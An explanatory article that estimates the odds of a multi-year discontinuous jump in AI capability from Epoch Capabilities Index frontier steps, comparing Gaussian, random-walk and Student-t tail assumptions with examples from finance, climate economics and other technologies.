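# How tail assumptions change the estimated odds of a multi-year jump in AI progress

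## What counts as a jump of five, ten or twenty years?

A discontinuity in technological progress is an advance that moves some measure of performance far beyond its past trend. People disagree about whether AI will have one. One way to estimate the odds is to fit a trend line to the scores of past AI models, then fit a probability distribution to the scatter of the scores around that line. The distribution gives odds for a deviation from the trend of any size, including sizes that nobody has ever observed.

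The last step is the problem, because quite different curves can fit the same scatter of scores about equally well near the middle and then diverge far from it. A single new model worth five years of ordinary progress is improbable enough to ignore under one curve and merely rare under another.

### Trend, noise and tail

Suppose a yearly test of some technology gives scores of 99, 106, 108, 110 and 117. The best-fitting straight line runs through 100, 104, 108, 112 and 116. This line is the baseline trend, and its slope of 4 points a year is a normal year's progress. Subtracting the line's values from the scores gives the residuals, which are −1, +2, 0, −2 and +1. These residuals show the noise, which is the variation that the trend doesn't explain.

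A score more than 10 points above the line next year would put the technology two and a half years ahead of schedule. The chance of this is an exceedance probability, the probability that a value is larger than a stated size. None of the five scores came close to being that far above the line, so the estimate has to come from the tail of the fitted distribution, which gives the odds of values far from the typical one.

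If the noise follows a Gaussian distribution (the ordinary bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2 points, a surprise of more than 10 points has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. A Student-t distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, which get heavier as a parameter called its degrees of freedom gets smaller. With three degrees of freedom and the same 2-point scale, the probability is about one in 130.

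It would be hard to tell these two curves apart from the five scores alone. In the range where the data lie, the chance of landing more than 2 points above the line is 16% under the Gaussian and 20% under the Student-t. In the far tail, where a multi-year jump would fall, the two curves' probabilities differ by a factor of about 27,000.

### Measuring a jump in years

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. The group cares about discontinuities partly because a large one on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can, could give a single party a decisive strategic advantage.

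Its worked example is computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another, and in 2007 the record rating jumped by a bit over five years of progress at previous rates. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, a later study of the same rating list, puts the jump at four years and dates it to 2008. It also attributes part of the jump to the testers' equipment rather than the programs. A strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, seems to have entered the list at the same time as faster test computers, and the average program on the list gained 120 points.

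The drop from five years to four may simply reflect a change in how the jump is calculated. Under the method that AI Impacts (2019) set out for its historical case studies, a researcher converts the gain since the last data point into years of progress at the past rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. A century of stagnation followed by a sudden century's worth of progress would therefore score zero. The method calls discontinuities "substantial" if they are at least ten years and "large" if they are at least a hundred, so a five-year jump would earn neither label. It also leaves the choice of past trend to the researcher's judgement, which matters a good deal because that trend determines how many years a given gain is worth.

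A simpler definition is enough for AI models. A frontier step is the gain in score from one record-setting model to the next, and an N-year jump is a single frontier step at least as large as N years of progress on the baseline trend. This definition doesn't subtract the progress expected from the trend between the two models. Subtracting it would make little difference for jumps of five years or more, because new records have recently come every 53 days on average and the trend adds only about 2 points in that time.

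### The index behind the scores

Those points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, computes by combining many benchmarks into one capability score per model. Single benchmarks measure progress poorly over long periods because they can't separate weak models from very weak ones, which all score near 0%, or strong models from very strong ones, which all score near 100%. The best models move quickly through the range in between, where scores are informative.

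Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how to stitch benchmarks together. Each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises as capability increases past that point. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known results, which makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The original paper used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any straight-line trend over time is not built into the method.

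The approach assumes that one number can capture what a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but use it for simplicity. In their own results, for example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, sets no maximum, and scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. A gain of 10 points is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a trend in points per year makes sense only because of this property. The property rests on the logistic formula above, not on any independent measure of ability.

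Published scores also change, because Epoch refits all of them together whenever new results arrive. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, while the edition of 1 September 2026 lists it at 153.06. GPT-5.6 Sol has 161.06 in that edition and 162 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The method has changed too, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Several frontier steps are smaller than these revisions of around a point, so mixing editions could create or erase a step by accident. All the odds calculated here therefore use only the September edition.

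### Twelve steps and three thresholds

In that edition, Epoch AI fits one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and a separate, flatter line to their predecessors. It uses two lines because *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability and found that a pair of separate lines predicted best across three of them. Thirteen reasoning models set records, meaning that each scored strictly higher on release than every earlier model. The scores and dates in the table are Epoch's, and the other columns are calculated from them by subtraction and division.

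| Model | Release date | ECI | Step (points) | Days since previous record | Step in months of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | – | – | – |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 96 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 | 2.1 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 | 2.1 |
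| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 56 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 | 2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 | 0.7 |

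Epoch's fitted line rises from 137.30 on the first of these dates to 161.95 on the last, or about 14.2 points a year. The models' scores are all close to the line. The furthest above it is o1's, by 1.6 points, and the furthest below is GPT-5 Pro's, by 2.2 points.

At that slope, a five-year jump is a frontier step of about 71 points, a ten-year jump about 142, and a twenty-year jump about 284. (AI Impacts calculates past rates by dividing the total gain by the total time, which would give 14.9 points a year and slightly higher thresholds.) The largest of the 12 steps, from o1-mini to o1, was 6.03 points. That equals about five months of progress at the trend rate, although the two releases were more than three months apart. The five-year threshold is almost 12 times as large as that step, the ten-year threshold about 24 times, and the twenty-year threshold about 47 times.

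Starting at o1-mini leaves out one slightly larger step. o1-mini, the first reasoning model on the list, scored 6.64 points above the previous record of 130.00, held by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A more recent step may be a little larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and Lee gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra. If no other model set a record in between, the step is about 8 points, though the two scores come from different editions. That would still be less than seven months of progress at the trend rate.

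A five-year jump, 71 points, is roughly the distance in the September edition between Claude Fable 5 and open_llama_7b, a small open model from June 2023 with a score of 90.83. A ten-year jump would be larger than the 108-point gap between the weakest and strongest models in the whole dataset. Jumps can also be converted into time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a task (in human working time) an AI system can complete. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a five-year jump would mean about 14 doublings, a factor of nearly 19,000. There is no evidence that the relation holds over so large a range, so the figure only gives a sense of scale.

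The ECI might not register a jump of that size. Epoch AI currently scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%. In Epoch's worked example, the coding benchmark WeirdML has an unusually gentle slope of 0.08 and a difficulty of 145.4. A model 71 points above Claude Fable 5 should get 99.9% on it. If the model did as well on every other benchmark, it would have no ECI score until somebody built harder tests. In that sense, the odds of an N-year jump apply to an idealised scale with no upper limit, while the real index extends upward only as fast as people write new benchmarks.

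The small steps are hard to distinguish from measurement error. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.33 to 165.76, which is wider than the largest step in the table. Errors that two models share will partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, but a step of 0.29 or 0.45 points could easily reflect no real progress. The variation in the 12 steps therefore comes from both uneven progress and uncertainty about the scores.

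### From odds per step to odds per year

A distribution fitted to frontier steps yields a probability $p$ that any one step is an N-year jump. Most people want to know the chance in a given year. If a year contains $n$ steps and each has the same, independent chance of being a jump, then the probability that none of them is one is $(1-p)^n$, and the probability of at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

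Twelve steps in 635 days is 6.9 a year, so $n$ is about 7. A 1% chance per step becomes 6.8% per year, and a 0.1% chance becomes 0.7%. Multiplying by seven works for small probabilities but overstates large ones. A 10% chance per step gives 52% per year, not 70%, because some years would have more than one jump.

Treating the steps as independent is convenient but probably wrong. If the trend holds, a model that scores well above it makes a large next step less likely, but a breakthrough that other developers could copy might lead to several large steps in a row. The number of steps also depends on how companies package their releases. GPT-5 Pro, which came two months after GPT-5 and scored 0.29 points higher, counts as a separate step. A company that held back such variants would produce fewer, larger steps from the same underlying progress. These effects change the yearly odds by a small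 factor at most, whereas the choice of curve in the made-up example changed them by a factor of thousands.

Conversely, a 1% chance per year of a five-year jump requires a $p$ of only about one in 700 per step. At that $p$, 12 observed steps would most likely all be ordinary, as they would if $p$ were one in 700 million.

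## How unlikely is such a jump under Gaussian noise?

The Gaussian is usually the first curve to fit to data like the 12 frontier steps. It has only two parameters, the mean and the standard deviation, and it describes sums of many small, independent influences well. Its tail is much thinner than those of the Student-t, lognormal and power-law distributions, so it gives the lowest odds of a jump.

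### The tail formula

The height of a Gaussian curve at $x$ standard deviations from its mean is proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}$. The exceedance probability at $z$ standard deviations is the area under the curve beyond that point:

$$Q(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int_z^\infty e^{-x^2/2}\,dx.$$

This integral has no simple exact solution, but a good approximation exists for large $z$. Write $x = z + u$, so that $u$ is the distance past the threshold. The exponent $x^2/2$ then becomes $z^2/2 + zu + u^2/2$. So far out, the curve falls so steeply that nearly all of the remaining area lies at tiny values of $u$, where the $u^2/2$ term is negligible. That leaves a constant factor $e^{-z^2/2}$ multiplied by the area under $e^{-zu}$, which is $1/z$. Therefore

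$$Q(z) \approx \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{z\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad \log_{10} Q(z) \approx -\frac{z^2}{4.605} - \log_{10}(2.507\,z).$$

For large $z$ the squared term dominates, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the number of zeros after the decimal point. Each extra standard deviation also divides the probability by a larger factor than the one before. The factor is 7 going from one to two, about 290 going from five to six, and about $2 \times 10^{19}$ going from 44 to 45.

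*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) converts these probabilities into waiting times for a bank whose daily losses are Gaussian. The bank should see a loss of 2 standard deviations (2 sigma) on about one trading day in 44 and a 5-sigma loss about once in 14,000 years. The expected wait for an 8-sigma loss is longer than the age of the universe.

### The odds per frontier step

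The 12 frontier steps on the ECI have a mean of 2.15 points and a standard deviation of 1.54. The baseline trend, to one more decimal place than before, is 14.18 points a year, so a five-year jump is a step of 70.9 points. Its distance from the mean is

$$z = \frac{70.9 - 2.153}{1.537} \approx 44.7$$

standard deviations, and the tail formula gives a probability of about $10^{-436}$ per step. A ten-year jump lies 90.8 standard deviations out and has a probability of about $10^{-1794}$. For a twenty-year jump the figures are 183.1 and $10^{-7281}$. Converting from odds per step to odds per year hardly matters here, since seven chances a year instead of one only turn $10^{-436}$ into about $10^{-435}$.

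The last digits of these exponents are not meaningful, because just rounding the trend up to 14.2 points a year would lower the twenty-year probability by about 20 orders of magnitude. The largest step, the six points from o1-mini to o1, has a much bigger effect. Excluding it leaves 11 steps with a standard deviation of only 0.98 points, and lowers the probability of a five-year jump (71 points) by more than 600 orders of magnitude, from $10^{-436}$ to about $10^{-1082}$.

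The Gaussian fit is tolerable within the range of the data. The largest step is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a set of 12 Gaussian steps would contain one at least that large about 7% of the time. But the fit also gives a probability of 8% to a step below zero, which is impossible because a new record is by definition higher than the old one.

### Shocks that vanish and shocks that accumulate

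Treating each step as an independent draw leaves open what happens after an unusually large one. Does the next model start from the new, higher level, or does progress fall back to the old schedule? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, distinguish two models of noise that answer this differently. They write $y_t$ for the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$ and $\mu$ for its average yearly change, which they call the drift. One model is scatter around a fixed line:

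$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t.$$

The shock $e_t$ affects only year $t$. A technology that is five years ahead of the line this year should be back on it next year, apart from a new and unrelated shock. The other model is a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad y_t = y_0 + \mu t + \sum_{i=1}^{t} n_i.$$

Here each year starts from wherever the previous year ended, so every past shock stays in the total. A technology that gets five years ahead tends to stay five years ahead, and uncertainty about its level grows with time even if the drift is known exactly. (Farmer and Lafond assume that the shocks are Gaussian on the log scale, which makes them lognormal in the cost itself.)

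Epoch AI treats the noise in the ECI as scatter around a line when it predicts a range for the next record-setting model's score. Its 90% range is about 8 points wide for June 2026 and 10 for January 2027. The range widens because the slope of the line is uncertain, while the scatter around the line stays the same.

The residuals of the 13 record-setters have a standard deviation of about 1.16 points, or one month of trend. On this model, a score five years above the line is 61 standard deviations out and has a probability of about $10^{-819}$. The exponent is nearly twice the earlier one because a frontier step is the difference between two scores that each scatter around the line. If their errors are independent, the difference has twice the variance of a single score and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.16 = 1.64$ points, close to the 1.54 calculated from the steps. The exponent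 is roughly proportional to one over the variance, so halving the variance roughly doubles it.

The ECI scores look more like scatter around a line than a random walk. In a random walk, neighbouring residuals should resemble each other, because they share most of their past shocks. The correlation between one ECI residual and the next is only 0.03. For example, o1 scored 1.6 points above the line, but the next record-setter, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.4 points below it. This is weak evidence, because there are only 13 scores and their measurement errors would hide a modest random walk by making neighbouring residuals look unrelated.

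The fixed-line model also has an odd implication for a large jump. If an AI model scored 71 points above the line and later models returned to the line, nobody would set another record for about five years. That might happen if the jump came from one unrepeatable effort, but the random walk seems much more natural if it came from a new method that other developers could build on.

### How well random walks forecast other technologies

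Longer histories of other technologies favour the random walk. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs, or in a few cases prices, for 66 technologies, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals, and the rest include transistors, DNA sequencing, milk and beer. The 13 they dropped include crude oil and nuclear electricity. The results therefore describe technologies that improved, and a forecaster can't always know in advance whether a technology will.

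They tested the random walk with hindcasts, which are forecasts made from a past year using only the data up to that year. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, extended it forward and compared the result with what happened. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 looked no more than 20 years ahead. Many of the forecasts overlap, so they also simulated thousands of artificial datasets of the same shape to see how much error the model would produce by chance.

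If $K$ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and $m$ is the number of yearly changes behind the drift estimate, the expected squared error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The $\tau$ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from the error in the estimated drift, which shifts the forecast further off course every year. (When the forecaster has to estimate $K$ as well, the errors follow a Student-t distribution instead of a Gaussian.)

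Real errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could match these larger errors by assuming that shocks are positively correlated, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They reported little evidence of heavy tails in the forecast errors.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) came to a similar view of the noise in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, which relates the costs of 51 products to cumulative production instead of time. In about half the cases, neighbouring residuals from a fixed line were so similar that the apparent relationship might have been spurious. Modelling yearly changes, which lets the shocks accumulate, generally fitted better.

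Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have noisier progress. Across the 53 technologies, the best-fitting straight line is

$$K = 0.02 - 0.76\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is negative because costs are falling. The line accounts for most of the variation in $K$ (R-squared is 0.87), and the standard error of the slope is 0.04. They knew of no prior reason to expect such a pattern. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

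For a technology that improves quickly, the constant 0.02 matters little, and $K$ is roughly 0.76 of a normal year's progress. The R-squared overstates the evidence for this ratio, because only five of the 53 technologies (transistors, DRAM memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) have drifts steeper than −0.12, and these five largely determine the slope. When Farmer and Lafond fitted a power law to the same points instead of a straight line, R-squared was 0.73 and the ratio was lower for fast technologies. At a drift of −0.5, $K$ is 0.62 of a year's progress under the power law, against 0.80 under the straight line.

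### From one release to one year

Under a random walk with drift, a year's gain is one normal year's progress plus a shock. To gain $N$ years of progress in one year, a technology needs a shock worth $N - 1$ years. If $K$ is 0.76 of a year's progress, the distance in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{N-1}{0.76},$$

which is 5.3 for a five-year gain, 11.8 for a ten-year gain and 25 for a twenty-year gain. The probabilities are about $7 \times 10^{-8}$ (one in 14 million), $10^{-32}$ and $3 \times 10^{-138}$ per year. This calculation assumes that the ECI behaves like the logarithm of a cost. Both tend to change at a steady rate, but nobody has tested whether their noise is alike.

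The estimate for a five-year gain is more than 400 orders of magnitude higher than the one from the frontier steps, although both use a Gaussian. There are two reasons, which an intermediate calculation separates. If the shocks in the ECI's frontier steps were independent and accumulated, then with 6.9 steps a year, the standard deviation of a year's total would be $1.54 \times \sqrt{6.9} \approx 4.0$ points, or 0.28 of a year's progress. That is 2.6 times the standard deviation of one step, while the size of a five-year jump stays the same. A normal year's progress also covers 14 of the 71 points, compared with 2 for a normal step. Together, these changes lower the five-year threshold from 44.7 standard deviations to 14.0 and raise the probability from $10^{-436}$ to about $10^{-44}$.

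The rest of the difference comes from volatility relative to drift. A typical fast-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data has yearly noise equal to 0.76 years of progress, nearly three times the 0.28 implied by the ECI steps. Raising the noise to that level lowers the threshold from 14.0 to 5.3 standard deviations.

| Gaussian calculation | Standard deviation (years of trend) | Five years | Ten years | Twenty years |
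|---|---|---|---|---|
| One release, scatter around a fixed line | 0.08 | $10^{-819}$ | $10^{-3269}$ | $10^{-13067}$ |
| One release, from the 12 steps | 0.11 | $10^{-436}$ | $10^{-1794}$ | $10^{-7281}$ |
| One year, with the ECI's step noise accumulating | 0.28 | $10^{-44}$ | $10^{-219}$ | $10^{-969}$ |
| One year, with Farmer and Lafond's volatility ratio | 0.76 | $7 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-32}$ | $3 \times 10^{-138}$ |

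It isn't obvious which level of noise is right for AI. The ECI may be unusually smooth because it combines many benchmarks and because several companies compete to set each record, so a delay at one doesn't necessarily hold up the frontier. Twenty-one months may also be too short to include the kinds of disruption that made the other technologies' histories noisy. Farmer and Lafond's series often cover 15 or 20 years, and some include clear changes of trend, which add to the estimated noise.

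The average ratio also hides large differences between technologies. Transistor costs had a drift of −0.50 and a $K$ of 0.24, so the same calculation gives a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-17}$ for a five-year gain in one year. For DNA sequencing, with a drift of −0.84 and a $K$ of 0.83, the probability is about one in 40,000. Solar panels improved much more slowly, with a drift of −0.10, but their $K$ was still 0.15, partly because their prices strayed far from the trend in the early 2000s, and their probability is one in 260. Even under a strict Gaussian assumption, the choice of comparison technology changes the odds of a five-year gain by about 14 orders of magnitude.

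Accumulation matters even more for the chance of getting ahead of schedule gradually. With a $K$ of 0.76 and independent shocks, a technology has about a 2% chance of being at least five years ahead of its trend after a decade. If shocks of the same size didn't accumulate, the chance would be about 2 in $10^{11}$. A series of good years could therefore produce five years of extra progress without any single jump close to that size.

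### What a probability of $10^{-436}$ means

The twenty-year gain in the last row of the table is a 25-standard-deviation event. In August 2007, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs explained a hedge fund's losses by saying that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Dowd and colleagues calculate that, under a Gaussian, one such day should occur once in $10^{135}$ years. They conclude that the bank was either impossibly unlucky or incompetent.

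They reject as irrelevant the defence that real losses have fatter tails, arguing that raising the probability by a hundred orders of magnitude would still leave it too small to matter. But a fatter tail can raise it by much more than is needed to make such losses unremarkable. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) discusses a similar excuse from the partners of Long-Term Capital Management, who blamed the hedge fund's 1998 collapse on a 10-sigma event. A Gaussian gives such an event a probability of about $10^{-23}$, while a heavy-tailed alternative of the same scale gives it one in 203. By Bayes' rule, somebody who had put the chance of the heavy-tailed distribution at only one in ten billion should still abandon the Gaussian after seeing the loss. Similarly, a five-year jump on the ECI would be almost 45 standard deviations under the Gaussian model, so it would be far stronger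 evidence that the model is wrong than that something extraordinarily lucky had happened.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, state the general problem. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If $X$ is the event and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

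Suppose someone calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, but the argument behind the calculation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening when the argument is flawed, its overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the calculated figure. Doubt about an argument could raise or lower an estimate, but an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall.

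A flaw can be as simple as an arithmetic mistake. Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess, even for careful people. Dowd and colleagues' paper contains such a mistake. They list the daily probability of a 25-sigma loss as a percentage, then square the number without converting it, so their probability for two such days in a row is 10,000 times too high. This doesn't affect their argument, but such mistakes are far more common than one in $10^{436}$.

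For the ECI, the more serious doubt is whether a Gaussian is the right distribution. It gives 8% probability to negative steps, so it can't be exactly right, but a tail probability at 45 standard deviations is reliable only if it is almost exactly right. Particle physicists customarily require five standard deviations before they claim a discovery, and *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) reports that statisticians are very sceptical even of this, because probability distributions rarely describe reality so far into their tails. Physicists at least have good reasons to believe many of their event counts follow a known distribution. There is no comparable theory of how much one AI model should improve on the last, so even the one-in-14-million figure, at 5.3 standard deviations, is hard to take literally.

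In Ord and colleagues' formula, let $A$ now mean that the Gaussian is accurate out to a five-year jump. If we are 99.9% confident in $A$, and the chance of a five-year jump per step is one in a thousand when $A$ is false, the overall chance per step is one in a million. The Gaussian figure of $10^{-436}$ adds a negligible amount to this total, as would $10^{-44}$ or $10^{-1082}$.

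## How far does a Student-t distribution raise the odds?

Replacing the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution raises the probability per frontier step of a five-year jump on the ECI from $10^{-436}$ to between $10^{-13}$ and a few in a million. The figure depends on why the forecaster chooses a Student-t. The forecaster may think that the shocks are Gaussian but have too few data points to know their variance, in which case the number of data points determines the degrees of freedom. Alternatively, the forecaster may think that the shocks themselves have heavy tails, in which case the degrees of freedom describe how heavy those tails are.

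### A tail that falls as a power

Let $t$ be the distance from the centre of the distribution, measured in units of its scale, and let $\nu$ be the degrees of freedom. The density is

$$f_\nu(t) = \frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu+1}{2}\right)}{\sqrt{\nu\pi}\;\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu}{2}\right)}\left(1+\frac{t^2}{\nu}\right)^{-\frac{\nu+1}{2}}.$$

The fraction in front, which uses the gamma function (an extension of the factorial), only makes the total area equal to one. Far from the centre, the 1 inside the bracket is negligible next to $t^2/\nu$, so the density is proportional to $t^{-(\nu+1)}$. Integrating from $t$ to infinity gives the exceedance probability

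$$P(T>t) \approx c_\nu\, t^{-\nu}, \qquad c_\nu = \frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu+1}{2}\right)\nu^{\nu/2-1}}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu}{2}\right)}.$$

The constant $c_\nu$ is about 1.1 for three degrees of freedom and 62,800 for eleven. Doubling the distance divides the probability by $2^\nu$, which is 8 for three degrees of freedom and 2,048 for eleven. Under a Gaussian, each doubling divides the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a Student-t with any finite $\nu$ gives far higher odds at large enough distances.

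### Gaussian shocks with an unknown variance

The standard deviation of the 12 frontier steps, 1.54 points, is only an estimate, but the Gaussian calculation used it as the true value. Farmer and Lafond derive how using such an estimate changes a forecast.

Suppose a forecaster has observed $m$ changes, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation $K$, and wants to predict the total change over the next $\tau$ periods. The forecast error $\mathcal{E}$ combines the new shocks with the error in the estimated drift. These are independent and Gaussian, so $\mathcal{E}$ is Gaussian too. Its variance is the expected squared error given earlier, $K^2A$ with $A = \tau + \tau^2/m$.

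Dividing $\mathcal{E}$ by $K\sqrt{A}$ would therefore give a standard Gaussian. But the forecaster doesn't know $K$ and has to divide by the estimate $\hat K$. For Gaussian data, $(m-1)\hat K^2/K^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of $m-1$ squared standard Gaussians. A standard Gaussian divided by the square root of an independent chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom is, by definition, a Student-t. Hence

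$$\frac{\mathcal{E}}{\hat K\sqrt{A}} \sim t(m-1).$$

Estimating the mean uses one degree of freedom. The heavy tail comes from samples in which the observed changes happen to be unusually similar. $\hat K$ is then too small, so an ordinary shock looks enormous relative to it. The chance that $\hat K$ is less than half of $K$ is 9% with five observed changes and less than 1% with 12.

For the next frontier step on the ECI, $m$ is 12 and $\tau$ is 1, so $\sqrt{A}$ is 1.04 and there are 11 degrees of freedom. A five-year jump was 44.7 estimated standard deviations above the mean, and dividing by 1.04 gives 43.0. The probability of a jump at least this large is then about $7 \times 10^{-14}$, or one in 15 trillion, per step. The probability is $3 \times 10^{-17}$ for a ten-year jump and $10^{-20}$ for a twenty-year jump.

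Almost all of the probability of a five-year jump comes from the possibility that the true standard deviation is about 14 times the estimate, or a little over 20 points. In that case the jump would be roughly a three-sigma event, which is uncommon but not extremely rare. The overall probability is still very low because 12 steps drawn from such a wide distribution would almost never be as close together as the observed ones were.

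The Student-t estimate is also much less sensitive to individual data points than the Gaussian one. Excluding the step from o1-mini to o1 lowers the Student-t probability by a factor of about ten, compared with more than 600 orders of magnitude for the Gaussian. However, the poor fit near zero gets slightly worse, as the chance of an impossible negative step rises from 8% to 10%.

### Weitzman's argument and a reply

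The economist Martin Weitzman based a theory of catastrophe on the same mathematics in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He considers a society that doesn't know the scale $s$ of the shocks to its future consumption. It has $n$ past observations and a prior belief proportional to $s^{-k}$, a form that doesn't depend on the units of measurement. If the shocks to the logarithm of consumption are Gaussian for any given $s$, averaging over the possible values of $s$ given the data produces a Student-t distribution. (With $k=1$ and an unknown mean, it has $n-1$ degrees of freedom, as in Farmer and Lafond's derivation.) The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption to the survivors rises exponentially. The expected value of that extra unit is therefore infinite, however much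 finite data the society has. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. He argues that it holds for other underlying distributions too, because uncertainty about the scale is enough to create a power-law tail.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the result assumes a particular functional form, no other information about the uncertain parameter, and no upper limit on it. Most of what scientists know about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide comes from physics, not from a sample of past outcomes. Nordhaus also uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue for a ceiling of around 12°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, which would cut off the tail. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of objection. He accepts that a bound would make the answer finite, but says it would still be very large and would depend on a bound that nobody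 really understands. In a paper on the dispute, Corey Dethier argues that the two sides disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities a policy-maker should consider.

Nordhaus's objection partly applies to the ECI calculation too. If we knew that the true standard deviation of frontier steps was at most 5 points, which is more than three times the estimate, the probability of a five-year jump would fall from about $10^{-13}$ to below $10^{-39}$. The higher probability depends on allowing for standard deviations of 20 points or more, although no step in the data is even a third that large.

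### Heavy-tailed shocks

The second reason for using a Student-t is that progress itself may be heavy-tailed. Most new models might be modest refinements, for example, while a few contain a discovery that makes a much larger difference. If so, more data won't make the tail thinner, because $\nu$ is a property of progress itself.

*Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) starts from a Gaussian whose precision (one divided by its variance) is uncertain. It models the precision with a gamma distribution and obtains a Student-t, whose tails get heavier as uncertainty about the precision grows. The same mathematics applies if the variance actually changes from one step to the next, so a mixture of quiet and turbulent periods can look like a single heavy-tailed distribution even if the shocks within each period are Gaussian.

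To compare different values of $\nu$ fairly, something else about the curves has to stay the same. A Student-t has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\nu/(\nu-2)}$ times its scale, provided that $\nu$ is above two. One option, which *Penalising model component complexity* (2014) also uses, is to shrink the scale so that every curve has the same spread. With three degrees of freedom, a standard deviation of 1.54 points requires a scale of 0.89. A five-year jump is then 77.5 scale units above the mean, and its probability is

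$$1.10 \times 77.5^{-3} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-6},$$

or about one in 420,000 per step. The table repeats the calculation for other degrees of freedom, with the mean and standard deviation of the 12 steps taken as known.

| Degrees of freedom | Five-year jump | Ten-year jump | Twenty-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 4 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ |
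| 5 | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| 7 | $1 \times 10^{-10}$ | $8 \times 10^{-13}$ | $6 \times 10^{-15}$ |
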